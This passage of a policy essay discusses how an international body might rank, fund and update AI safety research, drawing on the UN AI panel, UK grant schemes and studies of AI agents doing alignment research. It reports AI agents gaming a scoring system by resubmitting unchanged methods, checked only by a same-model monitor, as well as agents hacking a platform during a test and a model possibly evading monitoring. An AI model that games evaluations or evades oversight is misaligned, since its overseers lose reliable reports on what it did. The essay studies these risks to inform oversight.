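A popular compromise is to have scientists rank the projects and states choose among them. Scientists can then report unwelcome evidence without defending a budget, and politicians have to take responsibility for their preferences. The UN arrangement broadly follows this pattern. Its panel assesses the science, and governments will discuss AI governance priorities in separate consultations connected with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

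Some philosophers argue that nobody can draw this line cleanly. Richard Rudner made the best-known argument in 1953. He argued that evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose tests suggest that a model can evade monitoring, with a 10% chance that the result is a fluke. Given the same data, a scientist who mainly fears a catastrophe may accept the result, while one who mainly fears a needless ban may ask for another year of tests.

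Choosing what to study also involves values. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for giving frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Without an account of how the panel chose its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' interests. Those interests would not explain everything in the report, since none of the seven gaps the panel lists concerns control of AI. The panel could easily answer the criticism by publishing its reasons for including or leaving out a topic. It has time to do so before its next annual report, which is scheduled for the dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

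The panel's first thematic brief shows how quickly an assessment can become political. Published in September 2026, it examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked the platform Hugging Face during a test, and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Secretary-General Guterres backed the brief the same day and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further. That day, 22 countries also declared that AI must remain under human control. Although its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, the panel can choose the subjects of its briefs, and its choice of this one drew governments' attention to loss of control.

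Those who favour separation can accept all of this and still want scoring and weighting to be separate steps. Scientists' values affect the scores somewhat, but they determine the weights almost entirely. If one committee sets both in private, nobody can tell whether a project ranked low because it was unlikely to work or because the committee did not care about the people it would help.

A treaty body could make the division clearer by asking scientists for conditional rankings. In the invented example, they would report that project A comes first if risk reduction has more than 62.5% of the weight, and project B if it has less. States would then vote publicly on the weight, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly. This would prevent scientists from passing off their own values as a technical result and governments from blaming scientists for a political choice.

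The two groups would still have to agree on the criteria, because states know what they need to decide and scientists know what anyone can measure. If states thought the list left out something important, they could ask the scientists to score it, but they should not be able to change a score.

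## How a ranked list becomes research and stays current

Suppose states approve a list with "detecting training runs split between several sites" at the top. Before a laboratory can start work, someone still has to define a successful result, choose a team, fund it, and get it access to chips or models. Someone also has to check what the team delivers.

### From a priority to a project

A treaty body could award grants for projects that researchers propose, commission a specified product under contract, or employ researchers in a joint laboratory. Grants suit questions where nobody knows the best approach, such as how to build a test that models cannot distinguish from ordinary use. A contract suits a trial of technology for locating chips, because the body can state in advance how accurate the location must be. A joint laboratory would take longer to set up, and states would argue about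 where to put it. But rival states might trust a verification device only if their own engineers had built it together.

Public funders of AI safety have mostly used grants. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

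The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection. Applicants first sent a short statement, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged its relevance, feasibility and originality, how people could use the results, and whether the team was likely to succeed. The 101 applicants who passed then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an expert "research sponsor". A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals.

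Reviewers therefore rejected about seven in eight applicants based on a short statement, and the original timetable gave them one week to read all the statements. A treaty body that expected so many applications should allow more time for the first round, or let each reviewer reinstate one or two rejected proposals.

The average grant was about £450,000, or $600,000. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts what an extra $10 million could achieve in a research area, so their tractability ratings are weak evidence of what a grant of this size could do. At $10 million each, the whole £27 million would have paid for fewer than four of the survey's 105 areas. ARIA, a British research agency, concentrated its money more, putting £59 million into a single programme called Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

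The AI Security Institute also runs smaller schemes, including a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the Institute's *Grants*. A treaty body could copy this condition, which applies neglectedness to a single project, to avoid paying for work that a company would have done anyway. Another scheme has funded 20 projects on society's resilience to AI failures, which did not have to compete with alignment research because the scheme is separate.

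Researchers need computing power and access to models as well as money. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The Alignment Project can also provide credits for using companies' models over the internet. These let a researcher send a model questions and study its answers, but not examine its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments offer tax incentives to companies that submit their models to independent testing, and encourage companies to give researchers access to models before release. A treaty could go further and make access mandatory.

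Qualified researchers may be scarcer than computing power. Of the 31 respondents to that survey who favoured research on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. The Alignment Project tried to widen the supply by inviting applicants who had never worked on alignment, and its winners include economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Recruiting established scientists from other fields is quicker than training students, but the newcomers may spend their first months on ideas that specialists have already tried. Research sponsors could warn them about those earlier attempts.

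A grant agreement should also specify what the team may publish. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or cyberattacks and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help an attacker, or spoil the test if developers train later models on the published questions. If the treaty body sets these rules before work begins, a state cannot invent a security objection after seeing an unwelcome result.

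The Alignment Project pays teams monthly in arrears, and only after they have reported on their milestones. This protects the funder, but a small organisation may struggle to pay salaries while it waits, so the institute will consider an advance in exceptional cases. At the end, staff review a final report to check whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes. A team can meet them all and still get a wrong result, so a treaty body should pay a second team to repeat any work whose results inspectors will rely on.

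### Whether any funder follows a ranking

None of these programmes appears to publish a ranking of research topics and follow it. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute warns that more detail on a topic does not mean it is more important. Reviewers check whether a proposal fits the list, so the final mix of topics depends heavily on who applies.

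One winning project studies optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. This topic is close to the area that came last in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. The institute may have been right to fund it, since a strong team with a new idea can be a better choice than a weak team working on a popular topic. But without a published ranking, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers thought the topic was important or made an exception for the team.

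The coalition's funders may also score applications by their own criteria. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which have a commercial interest in what the research finds. There is no public evidence that any of them has used this right to block a project. A treaty body could accept companies' money without letting them score applications.

The closest thing to an international programme is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network mainly develops shared methods for testing AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members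 at talks in San Diego in December 2025 agreed in eight areas, such as the need to set clear objectives and report uncertainty, but did not settle what evaluators should prioritise.

In July 2026, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask whose decision a test would inform and which results would change it, then to start with a quick, cheap version. This follows the reasoning behind the value of information but doesn't require calculating it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this advice alongside the network's first guide to good testing practice, but mentions no joint fund or ranked agenda. Members also have their own national interests. NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, states that the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

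Nobody has tested whether following a ranked list produces better AI safety research than choosing among good proposals. A treaty body could begin to test this by publishing the rank of each funded project's topic, with a sentence of explanation whenever it passed over a higher-ranked topic. After a few years, outsiders could compare the projects that followed the ranking with those that didn't.

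### How quickly a list goes out of date

O'Brien and colleagues settled their list of research areas by the end of 2024, closed the survey on 4 March 2025 and published the results that May. In January 2025, while experts were still answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such models can improve by computing for longer on each question, so training compute becomes a less complete guide to their abilities. The survey report already named reasoning models as a source of new challenges since the survey. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list.

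Some parts of a ranking need updating more often than others. A new AI model does not change how much people value a free society over a rich one, so states could review their weights every few years. Tractability can change as soon as someone publishes a better method, and neglectedness can change with one large grant. A treaty body could therefore update these scores without reopening the political argument about weights.

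| Way of revising | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | A full ranking every year | Researchers and states can plan | A new danger may wait almost a year |
| Rolling updates | Briefs on single topics, or a survey that never closes | Quick and cheap | Nobody compares the new topic with all the old ones |
| Incident trigger | New scores after an AI agent escapes from a test | Responds to something that has happened | May come after serious harm, and favours dramatic events |
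| Capability trigger | New scores when a model reaches a set level on a weapons test | Can come before any harm | Fails if the test misses the ability |

The United Nations panel combines fixed dates with rolling updates. The UN (2026) promises regular assessments and thematic briefs "as AI evolves", with the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack came out months before that report was due, but it covered only one kind of danger, so a funder could not use it to judge whether research on runaway agents should now rank above research on biological weapons.

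O'Brien and colleagues propose a continuously updated survey, which would at least collect ratings of every topic. But if one group of experts rated an area in January and another group rated a different area in November, the second group would know about ten more months of progress. The organisers could deal with this by dating each rating and letting old ones expire.

Triggers would help a treaty body respond faster, but a company or state could try to exploit them. A developer that wanted public money for its own field might publicise a minor accident as a warning sign, and a state might deny that an embarrassing incident had met the trigger's definition. A trigger should therefore start a new round of scoring rather than move money automatically. For urgent matters, the body could declare a temporary priority that lapses after six months unless the full panel confirms it. MIRI's draft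 treaty handles emergency changes to compute thresholds similarly.

If the list is revised often, researchers will not begin a four-year project that next year's list may end. Plans can change quickly even without a new ranking, as the Alignment Project shows. When the AI Security Institute announced the fund's first grants, it said that a new round would open in the summer of 2026. By August applications were closed, and the institute thought it unlikely to run a similar programme that year, according to *The Alignment Project*, its overview of the fund. Groups that had spent the spring preparing for the new round may have wasted their time, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

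A treaty body can protect long projects by applying a new ranking only to new projects. Suppose it spends $30 million a year on three-year projects and starts a third of them each year. After revising the ranking, it can redirect $10 million in the first year, $20 million in the second and the whole budget in the third, without cancelling any project. A reserve would cover emergencies in the meantime. The body should end a project early only if the team misses its milestones or someone else has answered its research question.

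### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems that do research could make tractability scores go out of date even faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would fix ten known problems, including deception, giving in to disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Anthropic supported the study, and its Claude Opus 4.8 model powered the agents.

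Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see the scores and build on each other's work.

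For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 91% afterwards, the method closed 85% of the gap to complete honesty (0.51 / 0.60). Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made a model more honest on two benchmarks but no better on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

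The agents found working methods for all ten problems. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200, while a 48-hour run of five agents cost about $960, plus the cost of using the chips.

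However, the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers could not test their ideas and try again, whereas the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, the highest score probably owes something to luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, and a single round of feedback might have changed that. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% of the gap closed on deception against 20% for humans, compare the agents' result with the average human idea. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison and acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

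It is also uncertain whether the methods would work on the most advanced systems. In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, but the agent had been improving its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision, against 23% for two human researchers. But when the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

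Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so the true number could be higher. Anthropic has released the software, so an independent laboratory could repeat the whole study. A treaty body should pay for that before it changes any scores.

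If the results hold up, they would make problems that researchers can already measure much easier to solve. Agents could try hundreds of methods against a good benchmark for less than the price of a small grant. Good benchmarks would then be the scarce resource, as Wen and colleagues also conclude. A treaty body could pay people to build tests for failures that have none, and keep some of those tests secret so that agents cannot train for them.

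Other topics would change much less. An agent cannot shorten the years it takes to put a new meter into enough chips, or persuade a company to use a safeguard. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, so each experiment would be slow and expensive. If the treaty body raised scores only where agents make progress easier, its agenda would shift towards topics that have benchmarks, even though the worst dangers may be the hardest to measure.

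The most serious objection comes from four researchers at the UK institute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear test of success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Training agents to please human reviewers would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. If two independent safety tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time. If one model designed both tests and they share a blind spot, both could miss it as much as 10% of the time, and a panel that assumed independence would underestimate that risk by a factor of up to ten.

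Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A treaty body could score measurable and hard-to-measure projects separately.

It is less clear whether agents need people to set their direction. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results. In the earlier project, agents did much better when each received a different direction, because otherwise they converged on a few approaches. Both studies concern the choice of methods for a problem that people had already picked. Bowkis and colleagues consider dividing resources between research directions to be one of the tasks that are hard to supervise. An AI system that ranked a treaty body's projects could therefore make a mistake that its supervisors would not notice until the money had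 been spent.
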